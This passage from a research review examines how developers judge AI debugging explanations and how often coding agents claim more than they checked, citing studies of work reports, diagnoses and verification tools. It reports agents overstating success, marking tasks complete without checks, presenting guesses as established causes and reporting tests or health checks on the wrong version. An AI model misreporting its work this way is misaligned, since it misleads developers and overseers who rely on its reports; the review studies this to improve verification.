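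These answers describe what reviewers believe they do. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, telling people that an AI had written a revision had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly skimmed their agents' summaries and spot-checked the work. The survey may also have exaggerated the contrast, because it always asked about human-written changes first and put both versions of each question on the same page.

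The survey and the experiment don't necessarily contradict each other. A label shows a reviewer only where a revision came from. Survey respondents were thinking of real pull requests, which may also be larger, less familiar and harder to discuss with anyone who understands them. Rahman and colleagues describe their results as reports of judgment, not observations of behaviour.

Even reviewers who sincerely distrust AI-written changes may not be better at telling right ones from wrong ones. If they are only stricter with every change, they catch more errors but also reject more good changes. To tell the two apart better, they need checks that give different results for right and wrong changes. Many respondents reported moving towards such checks by running AI-written code locally more, inspecting its tests more closely and more often rewriting part of the logic themselves.

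### Wrong hints while debugging

A wrong diagnosis can do harm even if the developer eventually rejects it, because testing it takes time. Alaboudi and LaToza (2020), in *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, watched recordings of three developers at work and saw this happen with web advice. One developer found a Stack Overflow post about a similar error and said, "this looks like the problem I am having now". He copied the suggested fix, but the error remained and he stopped work. In his next session, he discovered that the real cause was a wrong parameter in a call to a software library.

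The researchers then gave hints to 20 people from a graduate course in software engineering, some of whom worked full time as developers. Each person tried to fix three small web programs. For one program they had no hint, for another they had two suspect lines of code, and for the third they had two possible causes with instructions for testing them. In each pair of hints, the first was wrong and the second was right.

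One program was supposed to make part of a web page visible. The wrong hint pointed to the property that controls visibility, while the right one pointed to a function that returns a collection of page elements, which the program had treated as a single element. Participants could find the actual cause by checking each possibility in the code.

Participants fixed 16 of 20 programs when they had possible causes, 13 of 20 when they had suspect lines and 11 of 20 when they had no hint. Alaboudi and LaToza describe people with possible causes as six times more likely to succeed, but this is an odds ratio, adjusted for the program and the participant's experience and knowledge. The unadjusted success rates were 80% with possible causes and 55% with no hint. With only 20 people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

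The suspect lines did not significantly improve success, although a line number is more specific than a general cause. Several participants said the lines narrowed their search but didn't show what was wrong. The possible causes deliberately left out details of the program, and participants wanted them to be more specific. A diagnosis may therefore need to include both a location and a cause, but its value also depends on whether it gives the reader a way to test the cause.

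Alaboudi and LaToza's participants always had a correct hint alongside any wrong ones, while the developer with the nightly job has only one confident account of a race condition. The experiment shows that a mixture of right and wrong hints can be better than none, but it doesn't measure the harm from a single wrong diagnosis.

*Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2020) studied patches, the code changes proposed by automatic repair tools, as debugging hints. Two of the debugging tasks came with only incorrect patches. In one, developers who received eight wrong patches succeeded more often and worked faster than developers who fixed the bug by hand. In the other, developers who received 24 wrong patches did worse than those who received none. The eight patches contained partly correct code, so quality may have mattered more than number. A wrong diagnosis could similarly help if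 it sends the developer to the right function. The diagnosis of the nightly job leads to the right lookup, but then sends the developer towards the cache instead of the configuration file.

Too much material can also put developers off. *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) describes an experiment in which developers received five patches for the same faulty line. All five passed the available tests, but only one was correct. The developers were reluctant to spend time on patches that made large changes, which worked against them on one bug because its correct patch was large.

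### Wrong help from AI

The studies closest to the topic of misplaced trust in an AI diagnosis used older models and, often, students. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) had programmers debug with GPT-4o mini. Programmers without the AI did as well or better on most measures. The exceptions were complete novices with simple bugs and experts in the programming language, who could use the suggestions to find a solution faster. The researchers describe a "hallucination loop", in which the programmer fruitlessly pursues a reasonable-looking suggestion. Experts often recognised and ignored such suggestions, but novices were at serious risk of failure.

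This benefit of expertise seems to conflict with Kaufman and colleagues' finding that experience made no difference. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. An expert debugging a program can notice that a suggestion doesn't fit how the language behaves, and can try something else when it fails. Someone judging a short assertion in an online questionnaire has fewer ways to use their experience. The debugging study was also small, so the differences it found between groups of programmers are tentative.

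*Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025) asked students whether ChatGPT's feedback on a program was correct. They struggled to tell unless both the feedback and the code were simple, and some believed in problems that didn't exist. The students who judged correctly had often run the code to check the feedback.

Some students in that study distrusted feedback because it contained no code, which suggests they treated code as a sign of reliability. Students also accepted some statements in a piece of feedback and rejected others, although each piece was either entirely right or entirely wrong. They apparently judged each statement separately, with little success.

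Specific help can also be less reliable than general help. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) followed 215 students through 6,693 submissions. Some students received hints in ordinary language, and others received test cases, which specify an input and the expected output. The researchers judged 92.5% of the hints helpful but only 66% of the test cases valid. Students with hints were more likely to finish and needed fewer attempts. Test cases had little effect overall, and their effect depended heavily on whether they were valid. Invalid test cases are especially troublesome errors because they look like checks and can make a correct program appear broken.

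Even accurate explanations don't always help beginners. *Not the Silver Bullet* (2024) had 106 students fix programs using ordinary error messages, messages written by experts, or explanations from GPT-4, and concluded that the AI explanations were ineffective in practice. *Effects of Hints on Debugging Scratch Programs* (2021), an experiment without AI, found that hints generally helped trainee teachers fix more programs and fix them faster, but one hint made experienced participants significantly less likely to succeed.

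Students cope better with AI errors when they already know that something is wrong. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) had 917 beginners write C programs with an AI model. When the model's code was correct, the system usually replaced it with a version with a small bug. The instructors had warned the students to expect mistakes, and failing tests showed them when the code was wrong. Students often repaired the planted bugs by editing the code directly, and their next attempt succeeded more often than it did after errors that arose from their own prompts.

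Someone reading a diagnosis has to decide whether to believe it. The students did not face that decision, because failing tests had already shown them that the code was wrong. The experiment therefore measures how well students repair wrong code after a warning, not how often they accept it without one.

### How few experiments vary both detail and accuracy

The table shows which of the main experiments varied the explanation and which included wrong advice. An experiment must do both to show that explanations make programmers accept more errors.

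| Experiment | What people did | How the explanation varied | Wrong advice included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* | Compared answers | ChatGPT's style or a human's | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Improved their own program | Comments or none | Correctness did not vary |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Judged assertions | Four kinds of comment or none | Yes, for half the items |
| Gao and colleagues | Reviewed code changes | None, partial or full | No |
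| *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* | Reviewed a code revision | It did not vary | Yes |
| Alaboudi and LaToza | Fixed bugs | Suspect lines, possible causes or no hint | Yes, always beside a right hint |

Only Kaufman and colleagues varied explanation and accuracy independently, and none of their comparisons isolates length or specificity. Few experiments deliberately give programmers a wrong diagnosis of a bug, and none of these compares a detailed wrong diagnosis with a brief one. Evidence that detail makes programmers accept wrong diagnoses therefore comes mainly from experiments with general readers, most of whom could not run anything to check.

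## How often do assistants claim more than they checked?

Coding agents often claim more than they checked. In one sample, 37% of work reports contained a false or unsupported claim. Rates in other studies range from 15% to 58%, largely because the studies count different things. None of these studies compares the accuracy of long and short reports, or of specific and vague ones, so they don't show whether detail makes unsupported claims more or less likely.

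### A sample of real work reports

The 37% comes from Yang and colleagues, who randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. They took one work report from each session where possible and had 435 left after removing those that were out of scope or hard to classify. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and a second checked the judgments.

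A claim failed if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what they established, but not merely because the agent hadn't tested it. For example, one agent claimed that installing some packages had created a particular file. It never looked for the file afterwards, but the researchers accepted the claim because the file hadn't existed before and this kind of installation normally creates it. They left claims unresolved when the evidence was missing, so the true share of reports with a bad claim may be higher than 37%.

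Bad claims tended to occur together. Of the 162 affected reports, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. Yang and colleagues don't give a rate per claim, but the scores they publish for an automatic detector imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims with a clear verdict, or one in five, were false or unsupported. The average report contained nearly six of these claims, so if the bad ones had been spread evenly, most reports would have had at least one, but only 37% did. A developer who finds one false claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the others.

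The open-source volunteers in SWE-chat may differ from programmers at large companies. The collection may also lack some failed sessions, because developers who abandon an agent's work don't always save the log.

### What the agents got wrong

To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases. They started with 1,221 passages that another research team had marked as inaccurate reports by agents. They kept those in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the error or corrected it. For 339 claims, the records showed clearly what the problem was.

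| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four files to a folder of six and reported a total of 14 |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent said a fix was already in a pull request, but the project had merged that pull request an hour before the fix existed |
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and promised the user a full list, but the search page still asked for 100 |
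| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed a missing message on the program's trial mode, but the user had a trial run in which the message appeared |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. They cover only claims that users challenged, so the mix across all reports could be quite different. Users soon notice when a supposedly finished feature doesn't work, but they are less likely to notice a wrong explanation if the repair makes the symptom go away, as it would if the nightly job skipped the missing region. The 12.4% figure may therefore understate how common faulty explanations are.

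Many assistants that overstated their success had done real work first. In one case, a program reported that tables were missing from its database. The agent added code to create them and told the user that the tables would now exist before the program needed them. The user restarted the program and saw the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its code discarded every database instruction because each block of instructions began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it described but had never checked whether the edit created any tables.

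This was one of 56 claims in which an agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. In another 110, the agent said the work was complete when an identifiable part was missing, and in 71 it promised behaviour that the program didn't provide under some relevant condition.

The 42 faulty explanations are the most relevant to misplaced trust in a diagnosis. In 25 of them, the agent presented a cause as established when its observations hadn't isolated it. In the other 17, the agent stated an incorrect rule about how a tool or program behaves.

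### How a possible cause became an established one

In the case of the silent audio program described earlier, the agent took a suggestion that one component might be at fault and reported it as the established cause. The component was the last in a chain that evened out the volume, adjusted it, and turned the result into a stream for an audio player. The agent made no observation in between that ruled out the other components.

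Later, bypassing the whole chain worked. This showed that the fault was probably somewhere in the chain, but not which component caused it. To find out, the agent could have measured the signal before and after the suspected component, or replaced only that component.

The report named a real function in the program and described a mechanism that would explain the silence. A developer who looked up the function would have found it where the agent said it was, but this would have confirmed only that the function existed.

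### A health check on the wrong version

In another case, an agent pushed a fix to a live service and then reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but for an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old program was still running and the new one had not started.

The old version being healthy doesn't show whether the fix works, so the claim was unchecked, even though the agent had a real result to cite. The developer could have discovered this by comparing the version identifier in the health check with that of the fix. The service's status page wouldn't have helped, since it would have shown a healthy service.

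Tests can mislead in the same way. One agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the project's main repository, and the user's pull request took its code from a contributor's fork, so the pull request hadn't changed. The tests and the push were real, so a developer who spot-checked either would have found nothing wrong.

In these cases, false claims often appear alongside real edits and passing tests. This makes them harder to detect than outright fabrications, because most of what the reader can easily check is true. After a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took a mean of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity, with medians of three messages and 5.6 minutes.

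### Right answers without the right evidence

The work reports cover all kinds of programming. Other studies cover only diagnosis and score the answer separately from the evidence, as Kwok and colleagues did in the database experiment described earlier.

The seven commercial models named the right cause in 431 of 896 investigations, or 48%. Of those right answers, 75 were unsupported, meaning that the model made a lucky guess after inspecting less than half of the evidence trail. On average, 18% of a model's right answers were unsupported. The other 465 investigations ended with a wrong answer or none, which was about six times as common as a lucky guess.

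| Model | Right cause named | Right answers that were unsupported | Average share of evidence trail inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 15% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 17% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% | 17% | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49% | 19% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 17% | 84% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30% | 23% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 16% | 84% |

The last column is the most relevant to explanation detail. Gemini 3.5 Flash inspected slightly more of the evidence than GPT-5.6 Sol but found the cause less than a third as often. An agent that has opened the right tables can describe them accurately and still blame the wrong one, so accurate details are evidence that it looked at the tables but only weak evidence that it understood them. However, an agent can score well on the measure of evidence inspected by opening nearly everything.

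Error messages explain many of the lucky guesses. In a pilot study with renamed columns, the error text revealed the column at fault. GPT-5 got every case right, but 92% of its answers were lucky guesses. In a separate test, hiding the logs but keeping the precise symptom barely changed how often agents found the cause. Replacing the symptom with a generic description reduced both correct answers and lucky guesses.

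Training can reduce the problem. Kwok and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward for inspecting the evidence as well as for the right answer. Its unsupported rate fell from 16% to 5%, and its accuracy rose from 29% to 37%. When they instead trained the model to imitate ideal investigations, its unsupported rate rose to 52%.

An agent can also have the decisive evidence but cite something else. In *TriFleetRCA*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) planted four kinds of fault in a system of small programs running on Kubernetes, which manages programs across several machines. They gave the collected evidence to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and asked it to name a cause and cite the lines of evidence that supported it.

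One of the faults was a network rule that blocked all outgoing traffic, so programs could no longer look up each other's addresses. Given evidence from the whole system, the model diagnosed this fault correctly in all five trials but never cited the right evidence, the rule itself. It cited errors and status messages from the affected programs, which were symptoms. Given evidence from a narrower part of the system, it found the cause in only two or three trials out of five, again without citing the rule.

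Patel and colleagues conclude that the model must have used the rule, since the rule was among the lines it received, but the model might instead have guessed the cause from the symptoms. Either way, a developer who followed the citations would find the programs that had stopped working, not the rule that had stopped them. For the other three faults, the model cited relevant evidence every time.

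The model's stated confidence could be high even when evidence was missing. In an early version of the system, the evidence did not show that a program had been shut down for using too much memory. The model diagnosed repeated crashing instead, with a stated confidence of 0.8. The experiment tested one old model on four faults, so it shows that good diagnoses can come with bad citations, but not how often this happens with current assistants.

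Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, examined the models' reasoning. They gave six freely available models alerts from two cloud systems with planted faults and asked each for the three most likely causes. Even the best model's three answers included the right fault in the right place only 36% of the time on one system and 9% on the other.

The researchers identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure and used GPT-5 to look for them in 3,073 investigations. Two authors checked a sample of 30 and agreed closely. The most common group of failures included inventing alerts that weren't in the data, relying on evidence too weak for the conclusion, putting events in the wrong order and asserting unsupported causal links. Investigations contained about five failures on average.

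Some failures predicted a wrong answer much better than others. Models were at least 45% less likely to find the cause when they fixed on one explanation too early, chose evidence arbitrarily, repeated themselves without progress or kept a conclusion that later evidence contradicted. Surprisingly, investigations with weak evidence were more likely to succeed. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement to name three causes. A model that was confident in one cause often had to add two with weaker support, and the scoring counted an investigation as both correct and poorly supported if one answer was right and another was weak.

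This is weak evidence that asking for more content can produce claims with less support. If a developer asks for three possible causes of a bug, the assistant may include the second and third only because the developer asked for three. But the models had between 3 and 104 billion parameters and were already behind the leading commercial ones, so the results may not apply to newer assistants.

### Tasks marked complete without a check

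Agents also make a claim when they mark a to-do item complete. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) studied 45 sessions in which one developer at Intel worked with a coding agent between April and October 2026. It looked at 322 to-do items that the agent had marked complete after editing files. For 186 of them (57.8%), the agent ran no check between the edit and the completion mark.

The researchers defined a check broadly, to include compiling the code, running the changed program or opening the page in a browser, as long as it happened after the last edit. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks. The first author missed many of the informal checks in an early version of the analysis, which made the agent look worse than it was.

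The 57.8% may still overstate how much went unchecked. If an agent finishes five to-do items and then runs one test that covers them all, most of the five count as unchecked. This may be why the rate was much lower for whole exchanges, from one message by the developer to the next. An estimated 23% of the exchanges that changed code ended without a check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17% to 36%). That estimate is adjusted for errors in the automatic classification of checks, but the 57.8% isn't. If the same error rates applied to the to-do items, the 57.8% would drop to about 50%.

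An agent can finish an item without checking it. Correcting a spelling mistake in a label, for example, rarely needs a test, and marking it complete would be accurate. Khan and K S therefore measured how often the agent lacked grounding for its claim that an item was complete, not how often that claim was false.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter standard in *AgentSWE*. They asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, then compared the final reports with the record of what had happened. They counted a report as unsupported only if the record contradicted it. A product's later failure on new test cases didn't count against a report about earlier testing.

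| What the final report said about the work | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| It was complete | 40 | 9 |
| It was partly complete or had failed | 21 | 0 |

All nine contradicted reports claimed completion. If the reports were independent, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. None of the 21 reports that admitted a problem was contradicted, but the true rate for such reports could still be as high as about 13%. A report that admits failure also makes fewer claims that a record could contradict. Even so, an admission of unfinished work may be a more useful sign of honesty than detail is.

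In four of the nine cases, the agent said that code worked or had passed its checks when the agent had never run the final version. One agent reported that its finished program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the agent had run.

Wang and colleagues also describe a highly specific report about the wrong version of a program. The agent listed several improvements, including changes to how the program handled unusual input files and saved its output. It had written these improvements in its fourth round of work, but the evaluation had selected the third round for delivery, and that version of the file was identical to the one the agent had started with. The report described real code that the user never received, much as the successful health check came from a service without the fix.

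### Why the rates differ

The rates in these studies can't be averaged or ranked, because they measure different failures in different units.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | At least one claim that is false or goes beyond the record | 435 work reports | 37% |
| Kwok and colleagues | Less than half of the evidence trail inspected | Correct diagnoses only | 18% |
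| Patel and colleagues | No cited line that shows the fault | 100 analyses | 25% |
| Khan and K S | No check between the edit and the completion mark | 322 to-do items | 58% |
| Wang and colleagues | A final report that the record contradicts | 61 final reports | 15% |

The rate depends heavily on whether you count claims or reports. In Yang and colleagues' sample, about one in five claims was bad, but 37% of reports had at least one bad claim because a report contains several claims. Patel and colleagues' 25% comes entirely from one of their four faults, so a different choice of faults could have given almost any rate.

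How the agent's report on the nightly job is judged depends on the definition used. Yang and colleagues would probably count it as a failure, because nothing in the record supports the claim that a race caused the crash. Wang and colleagues probably wouldn't, because nothing in the record contradicts that claim. Khan and K S would count the repair as checked, because the agent ran 41 tests after adding the lock. Kwok and colleagues would count the diagnosis as wrong, which would lower the accuracy score but not change the unsupported rate.

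A low rate under one definition therefore doesn't imply a low rate under another. Yang and colleagues' standard is the most relevant to a developer reading a diagnosis, because it is based on whether the evidence supports each claim. But their 37% rate covers reports on all kinds of work, and they don't give a separate rate for reports that diagnose a bug.

### Are detailed reports more often right?

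Detail is a reason to trust a diagnosis only if correct diagnoses are detailed more often than wrong ones. None of the studies here measures whether they are.

Kwok and colleagues found that the commercial models they tested inspected similar amounts of evidence whether they were usually right or usually wrong, so the weaker models had about as much real material to put into an explanation. This suggests that detail is a poor guide to which model is better. But a developer usually has one assistant and needs to know whether its detailed answers are better than its vague ones, which a comparison between models can't show.

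A comparison of long and short reports has to use the accuracy of the central claim, the one that names the cause of the bug. Counting bad claims would make longer reports look worse even if they were just as likely to be right about the cause. If each claim had an independent one-in-five chance of being bad, a report with two claims would contain at least one bad claim 36% of the time, and a report with eight claims would contain at least one 83% of the time.

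It also has to separate kinds of detail, since a copied line number and an inferred mechanism may relate to accuracy in very different ways. The likelihood ratio of 1.06 used earlier for an assistant was invented, and these studies don't give a measured one. The true ratio could be high enough to justify some of the trust readers place in detail. It could also be below 1, which would mean an assistant's detailed diagnoses were wrong more often than its vague ones.

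## How can an explanation show which claims were checked?

The simplest way to show what the assistant checked is to have the model state it in the explanation. Other methods rely less on the model's own account. An assistant can run experiments and include the results, each claim can be linked to a record that software can open, or the finished report can be compared with the log.

### Asking the model what it verified

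*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents declare whether they had verified their repairs. To finish a task, an agent called a completion tool and set a flag named `verified` to true or false. An agent that couldn't run the tests could finish honestly by setting the flag to false.

An agent can set the flag with almost no effort, but someone has to read the log to check it. In the main experiment, eight models set the flag to true 5,674 times. An audit covered only 54 of these declarations, supporting 37 and contradicting 17. Because the other 5,620 were not audited, the share of false declarations could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.35%.

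A yes-or-no flag also doesn't show what the agent tested. In nine runs where the program needed a missing software package, GPT-5.6 Terra set the flag to true after testing its repair in isolation or with a substitute for the package. It disclosed this limit in the text of eight of the nine reports.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether a reminder changes what an agent declares. They gave one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, 102 repair tasks, each with five different faults in its environment, such as source files that the agent couldn't edit. When the agent's failures formed a recognisable pattern, the software running it added a reminder with a list of the failures and a question about what work was still possible. If the agent asked for help, the researchers removed the fault and let it continue.

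A declaration counted as unsupported if no relevant check followed the agent's last change to the code. In the first phase, before any help arrived, the reminder reduced unsupported declarations from 13 of 510 runs to 5. Over whole runs, however, the number rose from 22 to 32.

Most of this rise probably came from runs that continued after help. The reminder made agents ask for help more often, so 217 runs resumed, compared with 83 without it. The resumed runs added 27 unsupported declarations with the reminder (about 12% of resumed runs) and 9 without it (about 11%). The reminder therefore seems to have created more opportunities for unsupported declarations without making agents more careful when they resumed.

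Neither change is firmly established. The p-values, uncorrected for multiple tests, were 0.035 for the fall and 0.156 for the rise, and a single AI assistant labelled the declarations. The reminder was about obstacles rather than verification, so a reminder to check the repair before declaring it verified might work better.

### Building the explanation from experiments

An assistant can instead run experiments while it investigates and use the log of them as its explanation. Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, built a system called AutoSD that does this. It follows a procedure that the computer scientist Andreas Zeller recommended to human programmers. For the nightly job, one round might look like this:

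1. **Hypothesis:** The job crashes because it reads the cache while another thread is refilling it.
2. **Prediction:** If the program loads the cache once and never reloads it, the job will finish.
3. **Experiment:** Switch off reloading and run the job.
4. **Observation:** The job crashes with the same missing-key error for "eu-west".
5. **Conclusion:** The hypothesis is rejected.

The language model writes the hypothesis, the prediction and the commands for the experiment. A separate program runs them, either by editing the code and rerunning the failing test or by using a debugger, which pauses a program at a chosen line and shows its values. AutoSD inserts the real output, and the model decides whether it supports the hypothesis. After at most three rounds, the model writes a fix.

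When a model runs an experiment to test its hypothesis, only the observation is independent of the model, which could still choose an uninformative experiment or misread the result. But the experiment may show that a hypothesis is false before the model presents it to the developer.

Kang and colleagues tested how much real observations mattered by having the model invent its observations instead. The model can signal confidence by indicating that it has finished debugging. With real observations, repairs that followed this signal were 12.4 percentage points more likely than other repairs to pass all the tests. With invented observations, they were 11 points less likely. An invented debugging log can look just like a real one, so the software running the model has to record the results itself.

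### Did the experiments help people judge repairs?

Kang and colleagues asked 20 people (eight undergraduates, six graduate students and six professional developers) to review proposed repairs. The researchers used 12 bugs, six from real projects and six they had created by altering short programs. Each person reviewed six repairs. Four were correct and two were wrong, but all six passed the test that had originally failed. Three of the six, chosen at random, came with AutoSD's explanation.

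People judged repairs more accurately with the explanation for seven of the 12 bugs, including five of the six real ones, and less accurately for two. They took about the same time either way. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because only about five people judged each repair in each condition. If explanations had no effect, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time.

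Explanations improved readers' accuracy on both of the wrong repairs to real bugs. One of the explanations was plainly bad. The model had set the debugger to pause at a line that the failing test never reached, so it got no information, and it then began to suggest that the test was wrong. Only 16% of readers found this explanation helpful, but those who saw it judged the repair more accurately than those who didn't. Kang and colleagues suggest that readers could see how weak the basis for the repair was. A polished summary of the same investigation might have hidden that weakness.

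For one of the altered programs, the explanation lowered accuracy instead, and the people who misjudged the repair had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny.

The study compared AutoSD's explanations with no explanation, so it can't show whether the experiments helped more than ordinary prose would have. More than 90% of the students said the execution results increased their trust, but the question didn't separate correct repairs from wrong ones.

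### Tying each claim to a record

A developer can also ask for the evidence behind each claim after the investigation is over. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes a scoring method for reports by AI agents that investigate faults in running systems. A second model, the judge, compares the report with the collected evidence and sorts its claims into four groups:

- **grounded:** the evidence supports the claim
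- **ungrounded:** the evidence doesn't support the claim
- **contradicted:** the evidence conflicts with the claim
- **complementary:** the claim adds a valid alternative view that conflicts with nothing else, such as a network problem that occurred alongside an overloaded processor

Each claim also has a weight between 0 and 1 for its type of evidence. A direct match with a tool's output has a weight near 1, and an inference has less. The score is

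> S = (G + K) ÷ (G + U + ρX + K)

where G, U, X and K are the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims, and ρ sets how heavily contradictions count. Kamelhar uses ρ = 0.5. The system accepts a report that scores at least 0.80, rewrites its summary if it scores from 0.65 up to 0.80, and investigates again if it scores less.

The sorting is more useful to a developer than the score. The diagnosis of the nightly job has three grounded observations (the line number, the cache lifetime and the tests) and three ungrounded inferences about the race. The table shows how two changes would affect its score if direct observations have a weight of 1 and inferences 0.5.

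| Report on the nightly job | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The six original claims | 3 ÷ 4.5 = 0.67 | Rewrite the summary |
| The same claims, after a new run contradicts the collision and its role in the crash | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | Rewrite the summary |
| The six original claims and three more true details from the files | 6 ÷ 7.5 = 0.80 | Accept the report |

Evidence that contradicts an ungrounded diagnosis would raise the report's score, because a contradicted claim counts half as much against a report as an ungrounded one. Adding true but irrelevant details would raise the score further, until the system accepted the report. A report containing only inferences that the judge considers grounded would get a perfect score, because the weights cancel out. An average over claims can therefore reward the kind of detail that misleads readers. A developer would learn more from the status of the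 claim that names the cause than from the average.

Kamelhar tested GSAR on short factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia, not on bug reports. The judges placed only 6% to 37% of the contradicted claims in the right group, depending on the model and the test. In another test, a different model wrote summaries that deliberately went beyond the evidence. GSAR tended to score these summaries higher when an independent AI grader rated them less faithful (correlation −0.24, 95% confidence interval −0.49 to 0.02).

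### Rejecting claims that have no valid pointer

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule, requiring each claim to point to a source before it is judged. Its system, SAURON, decides whether an AI agent has met a list of requirements. As it investigates, SAURON makes its own claims about the agent's work and gives each one a type of evidence and a locator, which is the address of a stored value, a passage in a file or an event in the log.

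A separate part of the system then opens the source. If it finds nothing at that address, it rejects the claim, however plausible it sounds. It checks exact claims, such as a stored value of $20,000, by comparing them with the source. Claims that need interpretation go to another model, which receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's argument can't influence it.

Under this rule, the claim that the nightly job read the cache while it was empty would fail immediately because the agent has no record to cite. The claim that a race caused the crash might be harder to reject because the agent could cite the error trace. The other model would then have to detect that the trace shows a missing key but nothing about two threads.

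Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 637 pairs of personal-assistant tasks, with a planted failure in only one task of each pair. The table compares SAURON with Autorubric, an AI judge that normally reads only the agent's final response.

| System | Planted failures detected | Clean versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, response only | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, with the full log | 84% | 13% |

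Autorubric flagged clean versions more often than faulty ones when given only the response. Many of the planted failures were visible only in the log, so a careful reader of the response would also have had difficulty finding them.

Sanayei and colleagues found that access to the log helped detect failures more than verifying each claim did. They measured detection with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of failures that get flagged). Removing the log lowered F1 by 0.15 from 0.96, while turning off claim verification lowered it by 0.03. The study used personal-assistant tasks, and the claims came from the verifier rather than the agent's report, so the figures may not apply to bug diagnoses.

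### Checking the finished report against the log

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built, works on coding agents' reports directly. It receives the complete report and the log of everything that happened before it, but not the user's later complaints or the agent's later corrections. It then:

1. picks out the claims that the log could support or contradict
2. compares each claim with the relevant records, looking for the kinds of problem that the researchers had found in real reports, such as overstated success and unproven causes
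3. labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives the passage, the evidence and a reason

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model, GPT-6 Astra, the same reports and logs and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. The table shows the results for 2,356 claims in 409 reports. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The last two rows are estimates calculated from the published rates.

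| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims missed | about 63 | about 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | about 42 | about 78 |

One agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but its code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the false claim, but the plain request missed it. If a detector misses such a claim, the developer may accept code that lacks the feature.

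A false alarm usually does less harm. Human annotators had accepted the earlier claim that installing some packages had created a file, but FaithDetector flagged it. A developer could check this in seconds by listing the folder, but frequent false alarms would lead people to ignore the detector.

About 3% of the claims that FaithDetector didn't flag were unfaithful, compared with 10% for the plain request. These rates depend on the researchers' own annotations, which may share some of the detector's errors. The experiment also doesn't show which part of FaithDetector's method made it better than the plain request.

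A report can also pass this check and still be wrong, for example if it accurately describes the result of a faulty test.

### A format for evidence labels

These methods can work together in one format. Each claim in a diagnosis would carry an evidence label with five fields:

- **Status:** *observed* if the agent read it in a file, log or message, *executed* if the agent ran something and has the result, *inferred* if it follows from an observation by a step that the agent didn't check, and *untested* if nothing in the record supports it.
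- **Record:** a link to the exact passage or output.
- **Version:** the code that the agent read or ran.
- **Scope:** what the record covers and what it leaves out.
- **What would refute it:** an observation that would show the claim is false.

Here are the six claims about the nightly job in this format. The name `7c1e` identifies a saved version of the code.

| Claim | Status | Record | Version | Scope | What would refute it |
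|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race caused the crash | Untested | None | None | None | The same crash with reloading switched off |
| The job read the cache in the gap | Untested | None | None | None | A log with no reload at the time of the crash |
| A thread empties the cache before refilling it | Inferred | A function name, `clear_and_reload` | `7c1e` | The function's code is unread | Code that fills a new table before discarding the old one |
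| The cache lifetime went from 300 to 30 seconds | Observed | `settings.py`, line 12, and its comment | `7c1e` | The values, not when they changed | An earlier version with a different value |
| The job crashed at line 84 | Observed | Last night's error trace | `7c1e` | Where the program stopped, not why | A trace that ends at another line |
| All 41 tests pass | Executed | Test log | `7c1e` plus the lock | No test runs the two threads together | A failure on the same version |

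The cause comes first because the repair depends on it. In the original diagnosis, the line number came first and the untested claims sat between details that the agent had checked. The table can stay folded away under a short summary:

> The job stopped at line 84 because the settings table had no entry for eu-west, but I haven't established why the entry was missing. The job may have read the cache while a background thread was refilling it, but I haven't tested this. Running the job again with reloading switched off would rule this out if it still crashed. I added a lock in case this is the cause. All 41 tests pass, but none of them runs the two threads together.

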